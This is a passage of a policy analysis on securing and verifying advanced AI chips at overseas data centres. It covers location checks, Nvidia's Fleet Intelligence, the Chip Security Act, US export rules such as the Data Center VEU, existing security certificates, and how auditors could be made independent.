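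CSET still rates ping-based location checks above the alternatives. Its researchers compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips, and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. A simulation can't establish how hard real smugglers will try, but the result is plausible because sending a message costs far less than sending an inspector to Malaysia.

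Inspectors would still have to investigate the alarms. Avellar suggests using pings first, then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage the scene or generate fake footage with AI.

None of this shows who is using the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving a US company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason to keep the customer checks that § 744.24 requires, but a weak reason to reject location checks, which are meant to show where the chips are.

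### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's tool for these checks is called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said in December 2025 that installing it was optional, that it could read information from the chips but not change anything, and that customers controlled the data. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the tool would estimate a chip's location from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

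The finished product may do less than that. In its May 2026 description, Nvidia said that customers enrol machines in "compute zones" and that the service checks the chips' identity and built-in software daily, but it did not mention measuring distance. If the location is just the zone the customer chose, a dishonest operator can enter "Singapore" for a machine in Shenzhen. The signed identity check is stronger evidence, but it works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

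On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia would also continue visiting customers' sites after delivery. The tool covered over 100,000 chips at the time, about as many as the US has agreed to let Qatar's QAI buy. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for refusing, and did not say whether the US government would get data outside its audits.

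Some sellers will accept the requirement if it speeds up licences. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes an executive at a server company with a Malaysian office who would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped get approvals. The executive also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

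### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in March that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On December 9, The Business Times reported that the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

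*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version of the bill, and the final text may differ. The March version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has gone somewhere illegal, as far as practicable with existing techniques. The bill also calls for a rule on reporting chips that the mechanism cannot clear, and any signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs.

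Periodic on-site audits would count as a mechanism under the Chip Security Act, although people often describe it as a tracking bill. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. An older draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would even have accepted a US company's certification that it kept continuous control of its chips. The Commerce Department could therefore end up relying on a worldwide network of location servers or only on signed promises.

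Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would let an operator prepare for them. The Malaysian case suggests that this objection is right. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mechanisms "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement them. Foster has nothing in writing, though Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes his account easier to believe.

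R Street raises the better objection that the chip would respond from the protected area that keeps customers' data private, and a new route into that area could help attackers. Attackers could also overload the location servers, causing thousands of legitimate chips to fail their checks at once. R Street concludes that a network path would defeat the purpose of the protected area. That seems too strong, because chips already send signed messages out of it for remote attestation. But the objection is a good reason to have independent experts test the software before anyone makes it compulsory.

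Foreign buyers may worry more about hidden access and remote shut-off. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, which the US government designed to improve security but which contained a back door for officials. It also describes "offline licensing", in which a chip slows down or stops when its licence expires. A government could use this to disable smuggled chips, or a hospital's chips during a trade dispute. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

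The provisions Rehman quotes concern finding diverted chips, not turning them off. A standard could also forbid any shut-off function in the location software and have outside experts check the code. This would give up very little for rented chips, since the provider can already close a customer's account. Governments would give up more with sold chips, which they have no other way to stop. But a shut-off function would also be a target for attackers, because anyone who stole its key could disable every chip that responds to it.

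### Who can open a server

A server with eight B200s weighs well over 100 kg, so it is hard to remove unnoticed, but a single chip module is much easier to carry. The provider should lock the racks, keep camera recordings where local staff cannot delete them, and check whatever leaves the building against a work order. Outside technicians need an escort who understands the work. Requiring two people to open a server hinders both theft and attacks on confidential computing that involve attaching a device to the machine.

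Vetting should depend on what a person can access. A receptionist doesn't need the same check as a technician with keys to the racks or an administrator who can edit the inventory from another country. For the riskier jobs, the provider could verify identity and past employment, ask about outside payments, and repeat the check every few years. Local employment and privacy laws will limit some of these checks. Screening by nationality is a poor substitute because citizens can be bribed too.

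Background checks identify only people who have already been caught, so the provider should also divide the work. For example, someone who removes chips for repair should not be able to mark them as returned. This is easy at a large site but awkward for a small provider with four technicians, which could ask the building's owner or the chip manufacturer to record the returns.

Executives also need checks, because they can overrule other staff. According to The Business Times, lawmakers are trying to understand whether Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, threatened national security. US officials allege that Alice Huang is a Chinese spy. Whatever the inquiry finds, requiring executives to disclose personal ties to large customers would be sensible and take little effort.

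### Owners and equipment

A provider's owner can order even well-vetted staff to let somebody in. In the United States, an interagency committee called CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers that a minority stake or a site near a military base or port can lead to a review. It also warns that investment, employment and supplier contracts may give people from countries of concern access to data that US rules protect.

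An international standard would need something similar for data centres elsewhere. The control test for customers would also work for operators if it also covered who can enter the site or appoint its managers. A minority partner who supplies the maintenance staff matters more than a passive 10% investor who never visits.

The building's own systems deserve the same attention. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing affected shops to throw away stock. An AI data centre also depends on cooling, so an attacker who could stop it could disrupt the chips without accessing any servers.

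WilmerHale recommends tracing power, cooling, security and network equipment to the countries where companies design, build, program, update and service it. For equipment that is already installed, the countries where it is updated and serviced matter most. A cooling controller made in Germany is a risk if an untrusted company can change its software remotely, but a metal pipe made in China doesn't carry that risk. Replacing all equipment that contains Chinese parts would be extremely expensive, so a standard should start with equipment that can be accessed from outside and could be used to stop the site or spy on its traffic. Suppliers who need remote access could get it for one repair at a time.

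### The Gulf agreements

US chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia depend on physical security, but the three governments have published little about it. When the White House announced the Emirati agreement in May 2025, it said the Emirates would bring their national security rules closer to American ones and protect US technology from diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

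The announcements did not disclose what those requirements were, including how often anyone must count the chips, whether the chips need location checks, who may work at the sites, and what happens after a violation. The Commerce Department disclosed slightly more about Qatar's later deal, saying it covers physical access, remote access and KYC. US law generally keeps the details of export licences confidential to protect companies' business information.

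Some secrecy is reasonable, because knowing where the cameras are would help a thief. But publishing how often inspectors visit, whom they report to and what the penalties are would not help a thief much. Without those details, a third country cannot judge whether a G42 data centre would meet a common standard, and a rival company cannot tell whether it is getting the same terms.

G42 reportedly agreed to remove Chinese hardware from its operations as part of the arrangements for Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. The commitment is clear, but outsiders would need an inspection report to know how completely G42 has carried it out.

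The Gulf sites also face air attacks, which guards cannot stop. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Governments have to provide air defence, but a standard can require the provider to have a plan for moving customers' work elsewhere. The plan should include a full count of the chips after an attack, because working chips can easily go missing from a wrecked building.

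## Assembling the standard from existing certificates and export rules

Large cloud companies already hold several security certificates, and companies that export advanced chips usually have staff who screen buyers and keep records. A drafter could take much of a standard for compute providers from the certificates and the export rules. The certificates are most useful for requirements on buildings, staff and logins, and the export rules for requirements on buyers and destinations. Neither covers much of how a customer uses rented chips after signing the contract, so that part would need the most new text.

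The US government combined certificates and export rules in October 2024, in a programme for approving foreign data centres in advance. The programme has probably ended, and no data centre is publicly known to have joined it, but its application form is still the closest thing to a full template for the standard.

### What the security certificates cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for information security. A company decides which part of its business to include, lists the risks to that part, and chooses measures against them. The 2022 edition has a reference list of 93 controls, from background checks to backups, and the company can leave out any control if it explains why it doesn't need it. A certificate therefore shows that the company has a working system for managing the risks it identified, but not how strong the protection is.

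A provider in Malaysia could limit the scope of its certificate to its head office and billing system, leaving out the hall that houses its 1,000 B200 chips. This limit would appear on the certificate, but a customer that only asked whether the provider was certified would miss it. A standard could fix this with one sentence requiring the scope to include every site, network and team that can reach the covered chips.

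ISO/IEC 27017 adapts the same approach to cloud services. Its 2015 edition adds advice on existing controls and introduces seven new ones, including controls for separating customers' virtual machines and removing a customer's data when the contract ends. It also calls for the provider and the customer to agree in writing on who does what, which is useful for protecting model weights. But it mostly addresses customers who share ordinary servers, so it would need more specific text on clearing an AI chip's memory between rentals and on checking the built-in software on a server that a customer fully controlled.

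A SOC 2 report is an accountant's assessment of a company's controls, based on criteria from the American professional body for accountants. The security criteria always apply, and the company can add criteria for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Because each company describes its own controls, two providers with clean reports may protect their chips very differently. But the report lists which tests the accountant ran and which ones failed, and an ISO certificate does not.

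NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and refinements that American agencies use to secure their systems. FedRAMP, the US programme for government cloud services, selects controls from it according to how much harm a breach could do. Under the catalogue's fifth revision, FedRAMP has 156 controls at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high. FedRAMP High is for unclassified data whose loss could cause severe or catastrophic harm. It is the most demanding of the schemes described here and the least accessible abroad, because FedRAMP exists to serve American agencies. A Malaysian provider without an American agency as a customer may have no practical way to obtain an authorisation, though it could follow the same controls.

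### Controls written for AI systems

Several organisations have recently written controls for AI, but most of these controls are for companies that build or use models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 areas. A month later, NIST proposed a series of overlays, which select and adapt SP 800-53 controls for a particular purpose, such as running a generative model or an AI agent.

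These texts deal with problems such as poisoned training data and prompts that make an agent misbehave. A company that rents out bare servers could do little about these problems because it doesn't see its customers' data or prompts. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on how organisations manage AI, also deals mostly with problems that such a company has little power to address.

Work on AI data centres is closer to what a compute standard needs but less finished. It includes the RAND standard for SL3 and the government framework that NIST put on its workshop agenda. Anyone drafting the security part now should build on those two projects if possible, because a second, slightly different version of SL3 would leave providers paying to comply with both.

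### Export-compliance programmes

BIS has long published guidelines on what a good export-compliance programme contains. American law does not generally require a company to have one, but BIS takes a good programme into account when it sets a penalty. The guidelines fit a compute provider fairly well, though they need some adjustment because a rental lasts for months or years.

The first step is management commitment, which means that a senior executive signs the policy, funds the compliance staff adequately and gives them the authority to stop a sale. The company then assesses the risks posed by its products, customers and destinations. For a provider in Malaysia, the main risk may be a reseller it hardly knows, even though nothing crosses a border when that reseller signs a contract.

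The company also works out which of its goods need a licence and screens the other parties against government lists. An exporter can do this shortly before each shipment, but a compute provider has to repeat it for as long as the customer has access, because a company can be added to a list partway through a rental, as Megaspeed's suppliers found.

Exporters generally have to keep records for five years. A compute standard should count the five years from the end of a rental, since a problem with a three-year contract may become apparent only near its end. Export compliance training usually focuses on sales and shipping staff, but a cloud provider also has to train the engineers who see the usage data, or nobody will recognise suspicious patterns in it.

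The last two parts of the programme deal with its failures. Someone who doesn't run the programme audits it periodically, and when the company finds a violation, it follows a procedure to stop the activity, keep the evidence, find the cause and decide whether to tell the government. BIS usually reduces the penalty for a company that reports itself. An exporter can stop by holding back its next shipment, but a cloud provider has to suspend a running service, so it needs rules on evidence and appeals that an ordinary compliance manual doesn't contain.

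The November rule has already pushed data centres towards such programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires them to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. Read literally, this includes a Chinese fund with 2% of a customer's shares. But the licence requirement uses the headquarters test, so the provider has to look for the 2% stake even though it may not need to act on it. A standard should set a minimum stake for these checks.

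The standard should also write out its own ownership test instead of referring to the American one. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions on listed companies to some of their affiliates, and six weeks later it suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. An international standard that referred to the US rule would have changed twice already and might change again in January 2027.

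### The Data Center VEU application

A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company that the US government has approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. The older VEU programme covers companies in China and India, and many of its members have been chip factories. The Data Center VEU programme extended this approval to data centres in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under an arms embargo. In October 2024 the eligible countries included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but not Malaysia, where most buyers did not yet need a licence.

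The rule's text in the Federal Register (2024) sets out what an applicant had to submit. Grouped by subject, the main items were:

1. The company's addresses, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and its ties to governments, armed forces and companies on US restricted lists.
2. The controlled goods it wanted and why the data centre needed them.
3. Its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it from naming them.
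4. The protection of each site, and the rules on which employees could enter it or log in.
5. An information security plan covering cybersecurity, logging, staff, incidents and, for a cloud provider, how customers' accounts are set up and managed.
6. A technology control plan stating how much compute each type of use requires.
7. The network's design and the companies that provide services to it.
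8. A plan for keeping Chinese equipment and suppliers out of the data centre.
9. Its export-control training and compliance procedures.

The fourth and fifth items resemble what an ISO 27001 assessor would ask for, and the first and last come from export practice. The sixth is unusual and probably the most useful for a drafter. Suppose the Malaysian provider applied today, stating that its customers would run chatbots and that no customer would need more than 100 chips. If one customer later had 700, officials could see the discrepancy without inspecting anyone's code.

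The form's main weakness is that it asks for descriptions but sets few minimum standards. A company could truthfully describe a poor security plan, and the officials reading it would have to recognise that it was poor. This can work for a handful of applicants, and BIS expected only ten. It would work much less well for an international standard, because officials in different countries would accept different plans.

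The rule's explanation also differs from its binding text. According to the explanation, the cybersecurity plan should include compliance with relevant NIST standards, but the binding list requires only a "cybersecurity plan". The explanation refers to prohibited technology and vendors, while the list refers to all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors, which would be much more expensive to meet. An applicant could not be sure which version officials would apply, so the binding text should include every important requirement.

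### Approval, reports and inspections

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviewed applications. It considered the company's export record, relationships with other companies, and ability to prevent misuse and diversion. It also considered the host country's export controls and whether the host government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology. A well-run company might therefore fail because its host government refused to give such assurances. That may be unfair to the company, but the host government can do things to a data centre that the owner cannot prevent.

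An approval letter would list the permitted goods and set conditions suited to the risk. BIS's examples included denying access to people working for companies or countries of concern, and capping the compute given to such customers. The company had to accept on-site reviews by American officials. It could use the chips only at approved sites, and could move them within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

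The data centre then had to report twice a year, giving its chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how it was using its compute, and what each customer was doing. This is more than any of the security certificates requires, but it is slow. A report on the second half of the year was due on January 15. If a customer began using 1,000 B200s on July 1, BIS might first read about it 198 days later. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, the chips could by then have performed:

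1,000 × 2,250 trillion × 40% × 17.1 million seconds = about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Half-yearly reports can show that a data centre still has its chips, but they arrive too late to affect a training run. A standard could keep these reports for checking inventory and require a separate notice within a few days when a very large customer starts. Frequent reporting seems practical. Gayed (2026) writes in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the reports tied to the exemption for American companies in Malaysia and four other countries are on a monthly cycle that began on December 1.

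Two other provisions show what can go wrong when a security standard depends on an export licence. The first released a data centre from its conditions on particular goods once those goods no longer needed a licence. This makes sense for export control, because the conditions replaced the licence, but customers storing valuable model weights at the site would still want guards there after the US government relaxed its rules.

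The second let the government revise, suspend or revoke the status. In 2025 it removed the Chinese plants of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the older version of the programme, with 120 days' notice, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People’s Republic of China*. That was much longer than the single evening Anthropic got in June 2026, but still short for a factory or data centre whose owner planned on years of supplies. A standard should separate the decision to certify a data centre's security from the decision to let it import more chips. A data centre that lost its import permission for political reasons could then keep a certificate that describes its security accurately.

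### What the AI Diffusion Rule added

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions, including for close allies. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Officials would review each application based on the destination, the amount of compute and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

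The rule divided the Data Center VEU into universal and national status. Companies headquartered in the United States or a group of close allies could apply for universal status, which let them build in most of the world. National status covered one country at a time and was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

The most important addition for a drafter was a set of minimum requirements. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists among them compliance with FedRAMP High, AI-specific cybersecurity measures, and security requirements for owners, suppliers and staff. The FedRAMP requirement corrected the main fault of the 2024 form, because applicants could no longer satisfy it by describing whatever they already did. It also avoided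 FedRAMP's problem abroad by requiring compliance with the controls rather than an authorisation. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule but a full year for three paragraphs of the VEU requirements, presumably because BIS expected those to take longer.

Under the questions and answers, the chips' owner should apply when different companies own the building, own the chips, guard the site and run the machines. If the owner cannot vouch for everything itself, it names the other companies, and BIS may require written assurances from them.

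Having the chips' owner hold the certificate is simple, but the owner can be the wrong party. An investment company that leases its chips to a cloud operator would be promising that the operator checks its customers properly, based on little more than the operator's word. It would be better for each company to certify the part it controls and for the operator to hold the overall certificate, since the operator can cut off a customer.

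Other additions limited quantities. A country outside the group of close allies could receive up to 790 million TPP of chips through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, not counting chips for approved data centres. A company with universal status could keep at most a quarter of its AI compute outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it.

A common standard should leave such limits out. They may serve a government's strategy, but a data centre in Brazil does not become less secure because its owner opens another one nearby. The limits were also a major reason foreign governments disliked the rule, and those governments are likely to reject security requirements that are tied to a quota.

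### What survived the rescission

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips and a licence exception connected with chip manufacturing, but removed the control on model weights and several other licence exceptions. Neither of the surviving parts sets requirements for how a data centre must protect its chips, and US export rules no longer have a special category for the weights of advanced models.

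It is less clear whether the Data Center VEU still exists. The separate October 2024 rule created it, so it could have outlived the Diffusion Rule. BIS's summary of the November rule doesn't mention it. Gayed reports that BIS deleted the whole Data Center VEU framework from the export regulations, but also says in the same article that BIS erased its "cap structure", which would be a smaller change because the 2024 version had no caps. The programme has probably ended, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one newsletter rather than a legal text.

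It is also doubtful that anyone ever used the programme. Approved data centres had to be listed publicly in the export regulations, and none is known to have been. The large Gulf deals went ahead through individual authorisations and agreements between governments. The Diffusion Rule changed the programme after three months, and BIS stopped enforcing that rule four months later, which left little time to prepare a long application and obtain assurances from a foreign government. The lack of members is therefore poor evidence that the requirements were too strict, but it does mean that nobody has tested them on a working data centre.

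The original version would be more useful now than when BIS wrote it. In the five countries where the November rule introduced a licence requirement, a local provider with good security could submit one thorough application instead of one for each order.

### Ten requirements and what is missing

The following table lists the main requirements for a compute provider, each with the closest existing text. The Data Center VEU has probably been repealed, but it appears often because a drafter can still copy its wording.

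| Requirement | Closest existing text | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership tracing** | The November rule's due diligence duty | No common test of control, and no minimum stake |
| **Customers of resellers** | Written assurances under the Diffusion Rule | Nobody has to pass on names or add up one user's chips |
| **Purpose of the rental** | The VEU technology control plan | No duty to compare the plan with actual use |
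| **Usage records** | VEU half-yearly reports, and SP 800-53 controls on logging | Security logs record logins, not chip-hours, and the reports come late |
| **Suspending a customer** | Compliance procedures for violations, and VEU incident plans | No deadlines, standard of evidence or appeal |
| **Weight protection** | FedRAMP High | No specific limits on outgoing data or on copies in chip memory |
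| **Separating customers** | ISO/IEC 27017 and FedRAMP | Little on clearing AI chips or checking returned servers |
| **Chip inventory and location** | VEU inventory reports, and ISO 27001 lists of equipment | No count by serial number, location check or record of repairs |
| **Site and staff** | ISO 27001, FedRAMP and VEU staff plans | Little on executives' ties to customers or on removing chips |
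| **Equipment and suppliers** | The VEU supply chain plan | Excludes everything Chinese instead of ranking the risks |

The rows on separating customers and on sites and staff need the least work, since a provider with FedRAMP High would mostly have to add a few procedures for AI chips. The rows on resellers, suspensions and usage records need the most, because ordinary security schemes have little reason to cover them. A bank that stores its accounts in a cloud, for example, does not want the provider to investigate what it computes.

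Filling a gap can be simple. The inventory control in SP 800-53 requires a company to list its equipment and update the list at an interval the company chooses. For AI chips, the standard could set that interval at one day and require each entry to include the serial number, the rack position and, where the chip supports it, a signed proof of identity. The provider would keep its existing inventory system and add a few fields.

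The suspension procedure is harder because no existing control can be extended to cover it, so a drafter would have to write it from scratch.

### Whether existing certificates are enough

A cloud company could reasonably argue that its existing certificates are enough. SP 800-53 covers insiders, suppliers, physical access and data exfiltration, so a strict assessor can ask about almost any weakness relevant to AI chips. Assessors and customers already know the existing schemes, and a new one would compete for the same few specialists and burden small providers most. BIS chose FedRAMP High as a base in 2025, which suggests that officials with access to intelligence considered it at least a good starting point.

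Critics reply that most of these schemes are designed for ordinary commercial or government systems, not sites that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to enter. WilmerHale considers American data centres distinctively attractive targets because they combine sensitive data, controlled chips and control systems that an attacker can manipulate. It also cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already inside critical infrastructure networks, preparing for later attacks. Defending against such attackers requires SL4 or SL5 security on RAND's scale, and nobody has shown that a FedRAMP High site would stop them.

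In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. Their victims included the US Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the chip controls. Microsoft held certificates under all the main schemes, so the certificates clearly did not guarantee safety from a capable state. But the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors, including the failure to retire an old key. Ordinary controls might therefore have been enough if Microsoft had applied them properly.

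That case leaves out what is probably the certificates' biggest weakness, which is that they depend on the company wanting to protect what it holds. An ISO 27001 assessment starts from the company's own list of risks, and a provider that plans to send some of its chips to China, or to rent them to a barred company, will not list that plan. It could do either without breaching anyone's security. Companies may profit from breaking export rules, so officials enforce the rules by demanding records and visiting sites. A standard needs this enforcement as well as the certificates' security checks, and no improvement to FedRAMP would supply it.

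The certificates are therefore enough evidence of a provider's ordinary security, and a provider that has one should not have to prove the same things again. They are not enough to show that a provider can protect valuable model weights, and they give almost no evidence of whether it is honest about its customers.

### Fixed controls or required outcomes

A standard can list the steps providers must take or state the result they must achieve. The January 2026 rule, as published in the Federal Register, requires "rigorous" KYC of chip buyers in China but doesn't list the steps, which makes it close to a required outcome. This lets a good provider choose whatever works best, but a careless provider can call almost any check rigorous until someone finds a barred customer on its machines.

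Fixed controls are easier to follow, especially for a small provider that cannot afford experts to design its own, but they become outdated quickly. A standard written in 2023 might have required checks that suited the H100 and omitted the signed location checks that newer chips make possible. A company can also install every required control without considering whether they work together.

The standard should specify a result and let providers choose the method when an assessor can measure that result. For example, an assessor can check whether every chip is in the right country, or how many minutes the provider takes to cut off an account. Nobody can measure whether a site would resist a large intelligence agency that has not yet tried to enter, so for that risk the standard has to list specific protections, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, even though some of them may turn out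 to be inadequate.

Customer checks are somewhere in between. A standard can require fixed steps and make compliance depend on whether the provider took them. Requiring that no customer deceive the provider would punish honest companies for their customers' forgeries, since no provider can promise that.

### One level or several

Several levels make more sense than one, as long as they measure security. A single level would be easy to explain, but it would be either too expensive for a company renting out 400 chips or too weak for one that stores a leading laboratory's newest model. The Diffusion Rule's two kinds of VEU status depended on where a company was headquartered, which is a judgement about nationality. Governments will keep making such judgements in their own laws, but a security certificate doesn't need to include them.

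Weight security and customer checks also need separate scales. Suppose a cluster of 5,000 chips runs only openly published models for a new customer with obscure owners. Nobody needs to steal the weights, but the provider should investigate the customer fully. A cluster of 200 chips that holds a dangerous private model for a well-known developer needs strong protection against theft and only a routine customer check. If the standard combined the two scales into one grade, the first provider would pay for security it doesn't need, or the second would get a good grade for checking a customer that is already well known.

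Having two scales makes certificates harder to read, and some buyers will look only at the higher number, but that seems a smaller problem than paying for the wrong protection.

### A new standard or an addition to an old one

An addition to ISO 27001 would be available in most countries, because companies around the world already hold that certificate, and ISO/IEC 27017 is a precedent for such an addition. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years, and the chips may change twice in that time. Chinese experts also take part in ISO's work. That would help make the security chapters international, but it makes it hard to imagine the same committee agreeing on how to identify companies with Chinese parent companies.

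NIST could probably produce an overlay to SP 800-53 faster, and the catalogue is free to use and more detailed. But governments that objected to the Diffusion Rule may not want to adopt another US document. They might accept the overlay more easily if their own agencies helped write it or could approve equivalent controls.

Additions also depend on documents that other people change. ISO/IEC 27017, published in 2015, used the numbering of an older list of controls. When ISO reorganised that list in 2022, cloud companies had to match controls between the two versions. A compute standard should refer to dated editions and name someone to update the references. Otherwise, two providers could hold the same certificate but follow different lists of controls.

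It is probably best to divide the standard into two parts. The chapters on buildings, staff, networks and weights could supplement ISO 27001 or SP 800-53, with a provider's existing certificate counting towards them. The chapters on owners, resellers, usage records and suspensions would be new, and could borrow from the VEU form and from banking. Each country would attach its own lists of restricted companies, because governments may never agree on which companies to restrict, even if they agree on security measures.

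A Malaysian provider that already had ISO 27001 would then extend its certificate to the data hall, add the chip inventory and the weight protections its customers need, and write new procedures for checking and monitoring customers. A large cloud company with FedRAMP High would have less security work but almost as much work on resellers. That would be fair, because a large company's resellers may have thousands of customers it has never met.

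## Auditing providers and having certificates accepted across borders

Even if the Malaysian provider fully complies with such a standard, a licensing officer in Washington or a customer in Brazil cannot easily verify this. They would have to rely on an unfamiliar auditor working under laws they may not know. The certificate is worth accepting only if that auditor had good reasons to be strict and saw enough evidence.

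### Who appoints and pays the auditors

To get an ISO certificate, a provider hires a certification company. A national accreditation body checks that company, and accreditation bodies in different countries review one another. Malaysia, Singapore and China all have bodies in this network, so a compute standard would not need a new network. But accreditation mainly shows that a certification company follows proper procedures. An assessor who knows computer and physical security well may never have traced a company's ownership across several countries, so an audit team would also need someone who has investigated fraud or sanctions cases.

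The provider usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid reporting problems. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Where factories hired their own auditors as usual, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. For the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

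A compute standard could copy this arrangement. Providers would pay a fee based on their number of chips, the body running the scheme would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat part of the work at some sites. The repeat checks would work best for chip counts, which the second team can reproduce exactly, and would help less with customer checks, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether a customer's explanation was good enough.

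Megaspeed is an especially awkward example of the usual arrangement, in which a provider chooses and pays whoever audits it. The American law firm it hired is to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its export compliance, according to CNA. The firm may do this honestly, but regulators should treat the result as Megaspeed's own evidence. US rules are inconsistent about independence. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires independent testing of the chips before they leave the United States but relies on the exporter's word about the buyer's customer checks.

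### Certified companies that failed

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to recognise genuine websites. It had passed its audits before hackers broke in during 2011. They issued themselves a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Investigators found weak passwords, outdated software and no antivirus protection on important servers. An auditor who had inspected the servers or tried to break in would probably have noticed these problems.

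The American retailer Target is a less clear case. An assessor certified in September 2013 that it met the payment card industry's security standard, and two months later hackers began stealing the details of 40 million cards. They got in with a password belonging to a refrigeration contractor. The assessor may have been careless, or Target may have met the standard when assessed, in which case the standard may have been too weak. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, so a compute standard should require an independent review after every serious breach at a certified site.

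Good laboratories also miss flaws. In 2024 researchers at the French company NinjaLab found a flaw in Infineon security chips that let someone with physical access copy a secret key. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, the main international scheme for testing security products. Reforming how evaluators are paid would not have prevented this, because they apparently missed the flaw despite looking hard.

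### What auditors would collect

One reasonable schedule for a site with several thousand chips would be:

| Evidence | What it can show | How a dishonest provider could beat it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | Whether customer files are complete | Write the files just before the visit | Yearly |
| **Logs** | Who used how many chips, and who opened a server | Edit records that it controls | Monthly, from copies held elsewhere |
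| **Test customers** | Whether staff turn away a disguised buyer | Learn to recognise the testers | Several a year |
| **Chip counts** | Whether the chips are on site | Borrow chips for the day | Daily by software, and by hand at least once a year without notice |
| **Attempted break-ins** | Whether the defences stop that team | Restrict what the team may attack | Yearly, and after large changes |

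Checking documents is cheap, but providers can easily prepare for it, so an audit that consists mostly of reading documents is weak. Auditors need to count chips during unannounced visits, since a smuggler can install chips for an expected inspection and ship them out afterwards.

Using test customers is the least familiar of these methods, but probably the best check on KYC. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 firms in more than 180 countries that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Contrary to the countries' reputations, firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in the United States.

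The number of tests needed depends on how often the provider makes a mistake:

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − share of disguised customers it accepts)^number of tests

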